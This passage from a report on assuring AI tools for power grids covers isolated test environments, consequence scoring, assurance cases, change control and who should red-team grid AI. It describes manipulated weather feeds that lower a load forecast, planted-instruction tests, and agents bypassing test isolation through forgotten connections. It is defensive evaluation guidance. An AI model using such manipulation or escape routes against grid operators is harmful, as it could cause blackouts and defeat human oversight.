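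3. In shadow mode, live data enter through a one-way link, so the agent can read measurements but can't send commands.
4. A separate computer stores the logs and can cut the agent off.

Before the agent starts, testers should run an ordinary program inside the test environment and have it try to connect to systems outside. If it succeeds, the test is not ready to start. Testers should repeat this check whenever someone adds a tool or changes the network, because one forgotten connection can let the agent bypass the other barriers.

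Tests on physical equipment need electrical isolation too. In 2019, Idaho National Laboratory began adding a transmission connection that separates the test grid from the rest of the site's power network, Energy Central reported. The change allowed more high-risk tests at transmission voltages. NLR's cyber range provides an isolated environment for red-teaming AI models.

Isolating the test environment makes the test less realistic. Many language models run on their vendor's computers, so an agent that uses one needs at least one outside connection. The operator can run a different model locally, but would then be testing a different system. If the operator keeps the hosted model, it should route all traffic through a separate gateway that permits only requests to that model and records each one. The vendor must also disable any of its own tools that could reach the internet, because the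 operator's gateway cannot block them.

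## From test results to a deployment decision

A test might show that an attacker can lower the hypothetical operator's load forecast by 250 MW. Managers deciding whether to use the forecast also need to know how that change would affect the grid.

### From model error to lost power

The conversion starts with the spare generation available at the time. Testers subtract the forecast error and the largest single equipment loss, and if the result is negative, the operator has to disconnect customers. Here are two forecasts that are too low:

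| | Mild night | Hot afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 10,000 MW | 20,000 MW |
| Forecast error | 1,200 MW (12%) | 650 MW (3.25%) |
| Spare generation | 3,000 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Left after losing a 900 MW generator | 900 MW | None (50 MW short) |

The night-time error is almost twice as large but harms nobody. The afternoon error consists of 400 MW of ordinary error and 250 MW from manipulation, and it leaves the operator 50 MW short. If homes use an average of 2 kW each at that hour, that is enough power for 25,000 homes. If starting another plant takes 30 minutes, those homes go without 25 MWh in total. Recovery takes longer if equipment has disconnected and crews have to inspect it.

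For lines, the distance to the limit matters more than the size of the error. Suppose a screening model predicts that a line with a 500 MW limit will carry 498 MW after a failure, but the actual flow would be 503 MW. The error is only 1%, but the model has missed an overload. On another line with the same limit, the model predicts 200 MW and the actual flow would be 260 MW. That error is 23%, but it makes no difference because both figures are well below the limit. Testers should record how long an overload lasts as well as its size, since many lines can carry a small overload for a short time.

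An accurate tool can also cause harm if its output arrives late or not at all. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a consequence assessment from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), therefore considers each tool's availability, accuracy and delay separately. If a tool that locates faults stops working, staff can probably do the job by hand, but if it gives the wrong location, a crew may dig in the wrong place. Delay is acceptable in long-term planning but not in a system that detects a falling line before it starts a wildfire. For the invented operator, an hour-ahead forecast that arrives 20 minutes late leaves only 40 minutes to start a plant that needs 50.

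### Ranking uses by consequence and autonomy

Stewart and colleagues considered 11 uses of AI in the grid and 10 kinds of attack, such as manipulated inputs and poisoned training data. They described what each attack could do to each use, then gave each use an overall colour from green (lowest consequence) to red (highest). Predictive maintenance is green, fault location is orange and autonomous grid control is red. For forecasting, they warned that false weather or generation data could leave an operator short of reserve.

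The researchers assigned the colours by judgement, and they note that the same use could rank higher or lower at another utility. Some descriptions also appear to be in the wrong rows. For example, the cybersecurity operations entry describes false thermostat data. An operator should therefore use the method but rank the uses itself.

The assessment also ranks the consequences of not using AI. These are high for fault detection, because outages may last longer without AI, and moderate for autonomous grid control. The consequences of AI problems in autonomous control are in the highest group, so these rankings are a reason to wait before automating grid control.

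INL has since turned the assessment into a scoring method called Cognito. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, ask a utility to score the possible effects of an AI failure from 0 to 5 in nine categories. A total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high. Medium and high totals require a deeper analysis of how the system could fail, which decisions it makes and when it should hand over to a person. The invented operator might score its forecast like this:

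| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Customers without power | 3 |
| Length of the outage | 2 |
| Safety | 2 |
| Damage to equipment | 1 |
| Privacy | 1 |
| Loss of critical data | 0 |
| Cost | 3 |
| Reliability statistics | 2 |
| Reputation | 2 |
| **Total** | **16 (medium)** |

If the forecast scored one point less for reputation, it would be low risk and would not need the deeper analysis. Adding the scores can also hide a severe danger. A system that scored 5 for safety, 5 for customers without power, 5 for the length of the outage and 0 for everything else would total 15, which is still low risk. An operator can avoid this by requiring the deeper analysis whenever any of those three categories scores 4 or 5.

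Cognito also has a catalogue that ranks common uses in advance. It puts grid forecasting in the moderate group because staff have several chances to correct forecasts made hours or a day ahead. The invented operator's forecast is made only one hour ahead, so its staff have fewer chances. Autonomous control is in the highest group because nobody can check an action before it happens.

Autonomy therefore raises the rank even when the model is the same. Stewart and colleagues recommend starting in shadow mode, then having people approve each recommendation, and automating specific functions only after the tool has met clear criteria, such as getting 99% of recommendations right. At that accuracy, a tool that makes a recommendation every five minutes would still be wrong about three times a day, so the operator also needs to know how much harm the wrong recommendations could do.

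One suggestion is that operators can relax automatic checks on the AI as their trust in it grows. This is risky because staff may become complacent over the same period.

### How rank should set the depth of testing

Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, the online version of the workbook, applies the principle that higher-consequence uses need more rigorous safeguards. It leaves the choice of tests to the utility. One way to set the number of test runs is to keep the expected harm constant:

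expected harm = failure rate × harm per failure

If a failure would disconnect 20 MW of customers and the operator accepts a failure rate of 1%, it needs about 300 random test runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. If a failure would disconnect 200 MW, the rate must be no higher than 0.1% to keep the expected harm the same, and showing that takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. People usually object more to one large blackout than to ten small ones, so the operator may want an even lower rate for the larger failure.

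The kinds of test should change with the rank as well. For example:

| Use | Consequence and autonomy | Tests before use |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of past outages | Low; staff can check the records | Fixed questions, planted instructions and attempts to reach restricted files |
| Hour-ahead load forecast | Medium; dispatchers can override it | Random scenarios, a search for the worst manipulation, and shadow mode through a summer |
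| Switching recommendations | High; a dispatcher approves each one | Long simulated episodes, false readings, and drills with wrong advice |
| Automatic switching | Highest; no time for approval | All the tests for recommendations, many more runs, and hardware-in-the-loop tests |

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries, recommends a similar progression from dedicated test systems to more realistic ones, and only then to live systems. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

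The guidance is voluntary and has no pass marks. Its most useful advice for a deployment decision is to set thresholds at which the operator goes back to a non-AI system. Those thresholds have to be based on megawatts and overloads, because staff could not tell from a general accuracy target when the grid is at risk.

### The evidence file

Managers need to see how the test results relate to the system they plan to use. EPRI's *SAFERai* describes SAFERai.power, a project to create a standard evidence file and assessment tools for AI in the electricity industry. The file would cover the system's purpose, data sources, abilities and limits, level of autonomy, and human oversight. It would also contain test results, the conditions for using the system, monitoring plans, incidents, and the changes that would require a new assessment.

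EPRI plans to keep the vendor's evidence separate from the utility's. The vendor would document the product version, its intended purpose and limits, and how the vendor validated it. The utility would document its own permissions, connections to other systems, procedures, training and monitoring. For the invented operator, the vendor might show that the forecast resists a false weather feed when the 3 °C check is on. That evidence would still be true if the operator's staff had set the check to 6 °C, but it wouldn't cover that setting, so the operator also has to record its own setting and repeat the test with it.

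Most of SAFERai.power does not exist yet:

| Stage | Parts |
|---|---|
| Published | The plan, including the contents of the evidence file and the split between vendor and utility evidence |
| Months 1 to 6 | The detailed format of the file and a method for classifying risk |
| Months 7 to 12 | Test protocols, a prototype register of AI systems and pilot evaluations |
| Months 13 to 18 | Version 1.0 and templates for safety and reliability cases |
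| 2028 | The full open-source toolkit |

EPRI has not published a start date for the numbered months. An operator that wants to deploy a tool before the templates are ready can still use the list of contents as a checklist. Even with a complete file, someone still has to explain why the evidence is good enough for a particular use before the operator can decide whether to deploy the tool.

### An assurance case for the forecast

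An assurance case explains how test results support a deployment decision. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, gives the evidence for each and lists the assumptions. Readers can then see which results support each step in the argument and what would happen if a step were wrong.

The invented operator's forecast needs a safeguard because the reserve cannot cover both the 650 MW worst case on the hot afternoon and the loss of a generator. The operator adds a backup forecast, a simple formula that uses metered demand and readings from its own thermometers. If the AI forecast is more than 100 MW below the backup forecast, software raises it to 100 MW below.

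Call actual demand *D*, the backup forecast *B* and the forecast that dispatchers receive *F*. In tests, the backup forecast was never more than 400 MW too low, so:

*B* ≥ *D* − 400 and *F* ≥ *B* − 100, therefore *F* ≥ *D* − 500

With 1,500 MW of reserve, a forecast error of 500 MW and the loss of a 900 MW generator leave 100 MW. The operator can now state its claim: when demand is above 18,000 MW, a manipulated weather feed and the loss of any one generator in the same hour will not use up the reserve. The claim has four parts:

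| Part of the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The operator has 1,500 MW of reserve that it can use in time | Dispatch records and start-up tests of the plants that provide it |
| No single generator failure removes more than 900 MW | The current list of generators and their maximum output |
| The software keeps the forecast from falling more than 100 MW below the backup | Tests with one weather feed altered, both altered and both missing |
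| The backup forecast is no more than 400 MW too low | 300 randomly drawn high-demand hours from many years, with no larger shortfall |

The evidence shows with 95% confidence that the backup forecast is more than 400 MW too low in fewer than 1% of high-demand hours. If there are 200 high-demand hours a year, errors this large could still occur in almost two of them. The operator should claim only that the backup avoids such errors in 99% of high-demand hours, not that it never makes them. A shortage would normally also require a generator to fail in the same hour, but heat can make both the forecast error and the failure more likely.

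The accuracy of the backup forecast is also the assumption most likely to fail, because demand can change in ways that past data do not show. Stewart and colleagues note that a data centre's consumption depends on its computing work, not on the weather or time of day. If new data centres can raise their consumption by 300 MW within an hour, the backup forecast could be 700 MW too low and the forecast that dispatchers receive could be 800 MW too low. Losing the 900 MW generator would then leave the operator 200 MW short, even if all its software worked correctly and nobody attacked it.

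The operator approves the forecast for dispatch, with these conditions:

- The software limit stays on. If the backup forecast stops, dispatchers return to the manual method they used before.
- If the AI forecast stops, dispatchers use the backup forecast alone.
- When large customers could raise their demand suddenly, the operator holds extra reserve equal to the possible increase.
- If the backup forecast is ever more than 400 MW too low, the approval is suspended until staff have found the cause.

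With this decision, the operator accepts a model whose forecast an attacker can shift by 250 MW, 50 MW more than the original limit. This is tolerable because the safeguard limits the total error, whether it comes from an attacker or an honest mistake. However, if the backup forecast is 400 MW too high, the software can raise a correct AI forecast by 300 MW, and the operator pays for generation it does not need.

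### When a result expires

A test result applies to the system and the grid that the testers examined. Stewart and colleagues suggest retraining or revalidating models perhaps every year or after major system changes. A fixed date is useful as a last resort, but the operator should also list the changes that end an approval early:

| Change | What may no longer be true | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly retraining | The model's response to false data | Run 50 fixed scenarios automatically and keep the previous model if the new one fails |
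| Vendor update | Any result for the old version, and the default settings | Repeat the fixed scenarios, the random sample and the search for the worst manipulation |
| New sensor or weather feed | The list of inputs an attacker can reach | Trace the data source and repeat the manipulation tests |
| New large customer | The accuracy of the backup forecast | Test it on new high-demand scenarios that include the customer |
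| New generator above 900 MW | The largest single loss | Recalculate the reserve before the generator starts |

The assurance case makes nightly retraining easier to manage. Its 500 MW limit depends on the backup forecast and the software, so it still holds when the AI model's parameters change. But changing the backup formula or the 100 MW setting would require a new case.

Forecasts can get worse gradually as conditions change. For example, as more homes install air conditioning, each extra degree of heat adds more demand. CISA and its partners recommend recording the AI's inputs and outputs and setting safe limits that reveal such drift. The hypothetical operator could investigate when the backup forecast is 300 MW too low, before the error reaches the 400 MW limit in the assurance case.

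### CIP-010 and changes in model behaviour

North American grid operators already have to control changes to important computer systems under CIP-010, one of NERC's cybersecurity standards. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved a new version in March 2026 as one of the 11 modified standards in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The new versions take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

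NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires operators to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of cybersecurity controls, and then to verify that the changes have not weakened those controls. The controls include network access, passwords and protection against malicious software. For the systems with the highest potential impact, operators must also test changes before using them and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. Operators with no high-impact or medium-impact systems are exempt.

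These rules can catch some changes to an AI tool. If a vendor sends a new model as a software update, the operator may have to confirm that it came from the vendor and that nobody altered it on the way. But a genuine update that made the forecast 400 MW lower on hot afternoons could pass every CIP-010 check, since the passwords, network connections and security software would all work as before. Nightly retraining is even less likely to attract attention, because it can change the model's parameters without installing any software.

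Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* makes the same argument about vendor updates. It adds that a vendor may switch on a new feature in a product the utility has already approved, or an employee may connect an approved tool to new data. Ampyx Cyber sells consulting services in this area, but the text of CIP-010 supports its main point. The standard is designed to find changes that weaken cybersecurity, and a forecast may get worse without any security weakness.

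An operator can fill this gap by extending its existing change process to cover changes in the model's behaviour. It could store the inputs from 50 past days, run them through the forecasting model every morning and compare the results with the approved forecasts. If any forecast moved by more than 100 MW, staff would treat this as a change needing approval, even if the vendor had not announced one.

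CISA and its partners also advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products. They want vendors to warn customers of any signs that the AI could give improper advice, and operators to be able to switch AI features off. A vendor can only report problems it knows about, so the operator still needs the daily comparison.

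## Who should carry out the tests

The hypothetical operator's own staff can run the daily comparison with approved forecasts. Deciding who should search for the worst manipulation is harder, because the people who know a model best usually work for the company that sells it. An operator has to weigh a tester's independence against its skill and its access to the system.

### Three kinds of independence

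The engineering association IEEE (2005) defined three kinds of independence in an annex to IEEE 1012, its voluntary standard for checking software:

- **Technical:** The testers did not help to develop the system. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools.
- **Managerial:** A separate organisation runs the tests. It decides what to test, how and when, and it can report its findings without the developer's approval.
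- **Financial:** The developer does not control the testing budget, so it cannot stop a test by spending the money on something else.

The current edition, IEEE (2025), covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

A testing team can be independent in its management but not in its funding. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* describes a NASA safety office that reported to the director of the Johnson Space Center, not to the Space Shuttle programme. But the programme provided part of the office's funding, so it could have put pressure on the office even though it couldn't give it orders.

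The 2005 annex describes five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who tests | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the lead contractor | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works beside the developers | Partial | Strong | Strong |
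| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Embedded | Developer's staff who check that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE counts the modified arrangement as financially independent because the testers have a separate budget. The National Academies consider it less independent because the testers' money and instructions come from the same organisation as the developers'. A separate budget gives little protection if the lead contractor can cut it.

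According to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require the classical arrangement when a failure could cost lives or cause serious social or financial loss. Automatic switching on a transmission grid would meet that description, but a tool that summarises past outages probably would not.

Technical independence is difficult for grid AI because an accurate network model is expensive to build. Most outside testers would have to borrow one from the operator or vendor. IEEE allows testers to share a simulator if a second one would cost too much, but they must first check it for errors that could hide faults in the system under test. To check a grid model, testers could replay several past equipment failures and compare the simulated power flows with the recorded ones.

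### Independence, competence and access

An independent tester can still do a poor job. Suppose the invented operator asks three teams to test its hour-ahead forecast. A security company with no ties to the vendor does not realise that only a low forecast uses up reserve, so it finds a way to raise the forecast by 600 MW but misses the change that lowers it by 250 MW. A university team understands the grid, but the operator gives it the model without the 3 °C check, so its results overstate the danger. The vendor's engineers have the knowledge and access to find the 250 MW error, but their manager leaves it out of the report until after the sale.

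The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that independent testers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But it had also found that the further a test team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers.

Two imperfect teams may do better than one. Suppose the operator's own team has a 60% chance of finding a serious weakness and an 80% chance of fully reporting what it finds, which gives it a 48% chance of doing both. An outside team that knows the grid less well might have only a 35% chance of finding the weakness but always report what it finds. The chance that at least one team fully reports the weakness is then about 66%, if their results are independent. If both teams use a simulator that leaves out the weakness, adding the second team doesn't help.

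### Six possible testers

These ratings are judgements about typical organisations, and individual ones will differ:

| Tester | Grid knowledge | Adversarial skill | Access to confidential data | Conflict of interest | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Medium | Varies | Full for the model, limited for the grid | Wants to sell the product | High for its own products |
| Operator's separate team | High | Often low | Full for the grid, limited for a vendor's model | Managers may already want the tool | Low at small utilities |
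| Peer operators | High | Often low | Limited by security and commercial rules | May expect leniency in return | Low |
| National laboratory | High at some | High | Needs an agreement | Its funder also promotes AI | Low |
| Commercial assessor | Varies | High at specialist firms | Needs a contract | Wants repeat business | Can grow with demand |
| Government evaluator | Often low | High at specialist bodies | Depends on agreements or law | Government may have other priorities | Low |

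The vendor should test first because it knows the model's internals and can fix faults before customers depend on the product. But a vendor that also chooses the threat model can make a weak product look strong, so the operator should repeat some of the tests under its own assumptions.

A separate team within the operator can test the real settings, feeds and procedures. If a vendor built the model, this team is independent of the developer in all three senses. It is not independent of the operator's managers, who may have promised their board that the tool will be ready by summer. The team should report to someone outside the project, such as the head of risk. Stewart and colleagues found that larger utilities can try out AI tools on their own testbeds and with research institutions, while smaller ones lack the freedom to experiment.

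Dispatchers from another grid operator would notice practical problems that a security specialist might miss, such as a switching plan that takes longer than the control room can wait. However, operators that review one another have a reason to be lenient, because each will also be reviewed. They may also be competitors. Stewart and colleagues describe VoltWrite, a generative AI platform that Dairyland Power Cooperative developed and now offers to other rural cooperatives. If Dairyland reviewed a different AI assistant for one of those cooperatives, it could be judging a rival to VoltWrite.

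National laboratories employ power engineers and specialists in attacking computer systems, and some have test grids. Their main weakness is capacity. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, Edmon Begoli, who directs an AI security centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said that an assessment takes people "months and months". His centre is developing tools to speed this up. A team that took three months per assessment and could run two at once would complete eight a year. Reassessing one product after each quarterly update would use half of that capacity.

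The laboratories also depend on the US Department of Energy, which both promotes and tests AI. The same article quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, saying that private companies need to be free to move fast. This is a good reason to ask laboratories to publish their methods and unfavourable results, although it isn't evidence that a laboratory would hide a failure.

Commercial assessors can hire more people as demand grows, and they learn from testing many clients' systems. Their income depends on clients coming back, which may discourage harsh reports. Some also sell repairs for the problems they find, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. An operator can reduce both pressures by paying a fixed fee whatever the result and hiring a different firm for the repairs.

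A government evaluator has no product to sell and may know about attacks that are still secret. It may also get access to a large AI developer's unreleased model, which a single utility is unlikely to get. But a specialist in language models may not recognise that a switching plan leaves the grid one failure away from an overload. The evaluator could test whether the model resists planted instructions, and power engineers could check the switching plans.

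The hypothetical operator could have its own team run routine tests on the hour-ahead forecast and hire an assessor once a year to search for new attacks. Automatic switching would justify the longer wait for a laboratory or an outside team with similar skills.

### How banks check their models

Banks have long used separate teams to check the models behind lending and other financial decisions. In the United States, the best-known guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter from 2011. The Federal Reserve replaced it in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators.

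The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A grid operator should give its validators the same standing, because a validator who can report a 250 MW weakness but cannot delay the launch has little influence on the outcome.

The regulators also say that a validation's quality depends on its rigor, not on how the bank's risk department is structured. This helps a small utility that can't afford a separate department, but a developer could also use it to argue that a colleague's review is enough. The utility should at least ask someone who did not build or choose the tool to rerun the most important tests.

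Banks often buy models without receiving the code or training data. The guidance still describes validating these models as important, whether the bank does it or hires someone else. It says a bank should learn about the model's design, development data and performance, then keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. A grid operator could use its contracts to require the same information from vendors.

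Some of the method works poorly for grids. A bank that makes thousands of similar loans soon learns how many borrowers fail to repay, but a grid operator may go years without a shortage. Grid validators therefore also need stress scenarios and manipulation tests.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the revised guidance as more flexible, with streamlined expectations for checking vendors' models. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of these systems. For now, the guidance is a reasonable template for testing load forecasts and security classifiers, but not language-model assistants.

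### Simulated attacks on European banks

Financial regulators in Europe use outside attackers as well as internal validators. TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank introduced in 2018, sets out how to run a realistic attack on a financial institution's live systems. One team studies who might attack the institution and how. A red team then imitates those attackers, while only a small control group inside the institution knows about the test. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together.

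The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial institutions to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years. Some may use their own red team, but they must bring in outside testers for every third test. The largest banks must use outside testers every time.

Grid operators could keep a permanent team that builds up knowledge of the system, and regularly bring in outsiders to check what it has missed. They could also have a separate group research the threats, so that the red team does not choose only attack methods it already knows.

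Live attacks are harder to justify on a grid than at a bank, because an operator can't undo a blackout the way a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment. So the red team should attack a copy of the control room's systems, with real dispatchers working on a training simulator. Bank tests mainly show whether staff notice and stop an intruder. A grid operator would also need a measure of physical harm, such as the reserve left after the attack.

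### CyTRICS and its AI counterpart

The closest US precedent is Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS), a programme that looks for security flaws in energy equipment. It began in 2018 and grew out of a research project at Idaho National Laboratory (Kleinheider, 2022, *CyTRICS*). According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)*, six national laboratories now contribute expertise.

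The Department of Energy directs the testing, and manufacturers provide the equipment. Schneider Electric, the first manufacturer to sign a formal agreement, explains that the programme prioritises components that are widely used, have a high impact or matter to national security. The laboratories share their findings with the manufacturer so that it can develop a fix, and the department alerts companies that use the component.

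The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems* describes a standard test process, report format and vendor agreement. The shared process and format make results from different laboratories comparable. The agreement settles in advance how the vendor and the programme will disclose and fix flaws, so they should not need to negotiate separately for each product.

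There is public evidence that the programme finds real flaws. CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, a page in a public security database, lists seven advisories about flaws that CyTRICS and three other groups reported to GE. It also lists an advisory in which ABB and Hitachi Energy thank a CyTRICS researcher. But participation is limited. Idaho National Laboratory announced the sixth industry partner in February 2024 and still counted six participants in December 2025. Because the programme is voluntary, a manufacturer that expects bad results can stay out.

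A flaw in a relay's software usually affects every relay with the same version, so one test can help hundreds of owners. But two operators that buy the same AI forecasting product may train it on different data and end up with models that fail in different places. A central laboratory can test the shared code, default settings and training method, but each operator still has to test its own trained model. AI may also be harder to repair than a relay, because retraining a model to fix one weakness can create another.

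Idaho National Laboratory modelled Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) on CyTRICS. Huffman describes it as a voluntary programme that will use a transparent method vetted by experts from utilities, laboratories and the federal government. TAIGR began with a two-day workshop in 2025, where many vendors acknowledged having no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. The laboratory and its industry partners then started AMARANTH, an AI safety and resilience project funded by the Department of Energy's Grid Deployment Office.

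TAIGR does not appear to have published any test results. The laboratory's consequence assessment, which Stewart and colleagues wrote for the same office, does not test products. A utility can't yet choose a product based on a TAIGR result. The programme's influence will depend on whether vendors volunteer systems that might fail.

### Who is writing the SAFERai.power tests

EPRI (2026) names 28 founding members of its SAFERai.power project. They include 20 utilities and other power companies, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and NERC. The other five are the technology companies Microsoft, NVIDIA, HData, SHI International and World Wide Technology.

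Having grid operators, utilities and technology companies all contribute to the test method has clear advantages. PJM and MISO know how a bad recommendation could affect a large transmission grid, and utilities know what their staff can realistically check. Technology companies can explain how their systems fail and what evidence they can provide. A method written without the technology companies might require records that no product keeps.

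The members also have reasons to prefer an easy test. A vendor benefits from scenarios that its products already handle well, and a utility that has bought a tool benefits from a low pass mark. NERC's position is different because it writes reliability standards. If it later based one on this method, it would be judging work it had helped to produce. The members include no national laboratory, and neither SHI International nor World Wide Technology fills that gap, since both sell technology to other organisations.

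None of this shows that the tests will be weak. The toolkit will be open-source, so outsiders will be able to inspect the criteria and point out omissions. EPRI could go further by publishing members' objections and asking a non-member to write a set of test scenarios and keep them private. Utilities will use the toolkit to assess AI systems themselves, so without an outside check, a utility could assess its own purchase with questions that the vendor helped write.

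### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the findings

Vendors sometimes pay for tests of their own products. This spares utilities the cost, but it becomes a problem when the vendor also chooses the tester and decides what to publish. Suppose a vendor hires three firms, and each has an independent 50% chance of missing a serious weakness. The chance that at least one gives a clean report is 87.5%, and the vendor can show customers that report and withhold the others.

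The vendor can pay for the tests without controlling them. It could put the fee into a fund run by a group of operators. The group would choose the tester and agree on the threat model before work starts. It would also list every test at the start, so that a missing report would be noticeable. If an operator pays directly, the same rules protect the tester from managers who want the tool approved.

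IEEE's reporting rule is that the testers give their findings to the developer and the project's managers at the same time. For grid AI, these would be the vendor and the operator. The contract should also let the operator warn other users of the product, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise leave them exposed to a weakness that the vendor already knows about.

When a test finds a failure, the vendor needs the exact inputs that caused it, while other customers need to know which versions are at risk and what to do until there is a fix. The public can see a summary with the threat model, the size of the error and the date of the repair. CyTRICS plans a similar arrangement, in which laboratories, industry and vendors would use a shared database to manage the timing of disclosure.

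The testers also need confidential data from the operator, such as its network model and the demand of large customers. The safest option is to have the testers work on the operator's computers and take away only the results. This may prevent them from using some of their own tools, which would reduce their technical independence. One compromise is to let them develop attacks on an artificial grid elsewhere, then rerun the most damaging ones on the real network model at the operator's site.

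### How small utilities could share tests

A small utility often cannot afford a red team or persuade a vendor to open its product to one. A group of utilities has more money and bargaining power. Members that use the same product can share one detailed test of its code, default settings and resistance to attack. Each then runs a short local test with its own data, settings and staff.

For example, if a detailed test costs $300,000, 30 utilities would pay $9 million to commission one each. Sharing a single test would cost them $10,000 each, and adding a $5,000 local test would raise the total to $15,000 per utility. The local test might take two or three days and cover the most important readings, the alarm settings, and the procedure for switching the tool off.

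The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already allows financial institutions that depend on the same technology supplier to take part in a pooled test directed by one of them. Electricity cooperatives could similarly let their largest member direct a shared test, unless that member sells the product.

Sharing a tester also means that one missed weakness leaves all 30 utilities exposed to the same attack. The group could hire a second, smaller team that has not seen the first team's report. At $150,000, the second team would add $5,000 to each utility's bill.

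## Who can require and certify the tests

The 30 utilities in that example share a test voluntarily. A vendor can refuse to take part, and a utility that has already bought a tool may not want to learn about its weaknesses. A regulator can compel them to take part only if the law gives it power over AI on the grid. Most existing rules cover computer security and barely address how a model behaves.

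### Testing, auditing, certifying and accrediting

Vendors may call a product tested, audited or certified, and each word means something different:

| Activity | What someone checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How a system behaves | Testers lower one weather feed and measure the change in the forecast |
| Auditing | Whether an organisation follows a rule or its own procedures | An auditor checks that the operator reran its fixed scenarios after each update |
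| Certifying a product | Whether a particular product and version meets a standard | A certifier confirms that version 4 of a forecasting tool passed the required tests |
| Certifying an organisation | Whether a company's way of working meets a standard | A certifier confirms that the vendor has a procedure for managing AI risks |
| Accrediting a certifier | Whether the certifier is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body reviews the certifier's staff and methods |

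A certified company can therefore supply a product that no one outside the company has tested. An accredited certifier can also issue a sound certificate against a standard that leaves out the danger a grid operator cares about.

### What the ISO and IEC standards cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. A certified organisation has to assess its AI risks, decide what to do about them and review the results. The standard's controls include verification and validation, but each organisation chooses its own methods and pass marks. The vendor of the invented operator's forecast could therefore be certified even though an attacker can lower the forecast by 250 MW.

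Buyers should also read the scope of the certificate, because it may cover only one department or line of business. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits in between. The auditors inspect records and interview staff, but they aren't required to test a model by attacking it.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier's auditors know enough about AI. This makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more trustworthy, but the certificate still doesn't show that a product has been tested.

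IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Certifiers use different parts for different things:

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 62443-2-1 | The security programme of the company that owns the equipment |
| 62443-2-4 | The security practices of companies that install and maintain it |
| 62443-3-3 | The security functions of a complete control system |
| 62443-4-1 | The vendor's development process, including penetration testing |
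| 62443-4-2 | The security functions of a single component |

The series also defines four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. These levels are closer to a threat model than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But the requirements cover things such as passwords, encryption and access control. A certified gateway could stop an outsider from altering a temperature on its way to the control room. It would still accept a false temperature from a weather supplier whose computers an attacker controlled, because the data would come from the right sender in the right format.

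Another series, ISO/IEC 24029, describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, including formal proofs. It could help a certifier choose methods, but it doesn't specify how many megawatts of error a grid can tolerate. None of these standards combines the threat model, test method and limit on physical harm that a useful product certificate for grid AI would need.

### What FERC and NERC can require

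In the United States, Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, would provide the authority to require tests of AI on the transmission grid. NERC drafts reliability standards, and FERC approves them or sends them back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, as it did for extreme heat and cold, but it can't write the standard itself. Once a standard takes effect, NERC and its regional bodies check compliance and can impose fines, subject to FERC's review. The maximum fine is more than $1 million per violation per day.

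The standards apply to the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid. They do not cover software vendors, so a standard could require a grid operator to have its forecast tested but could not directly require the vendor to hand over its model. The operator would have to obtain access by contract. Section 215 also excludes local distribution, which leaves oversight of many utilities' AI tools to the states.

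No mandatory reliability standard appears to require adversarial tests of AI. The cybersecurity standards that FERC approved in March 2026 cover virtualization (running several simulated computers on one machine), passwords, intrusion detection and the definition of a control center, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. FERC approved one of them, CIP-003-11, because it reduces the risk of compromise of low-impact systems (Federal Register, 2026). Better passwords may keep an attacker away from a model's inputs, but they don't test what would happen if an attacker reached those inputs.

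Three existing requirements come closest:

| Requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessments under CIP-010 | They look for security weaknesses, such as open network ports, and can miss a forecast that is easy to mislead |
| Procedures for the quality of real-time data and analysis, under TOP-010 | The operator sets its own criteria and need not simulate an attacker |
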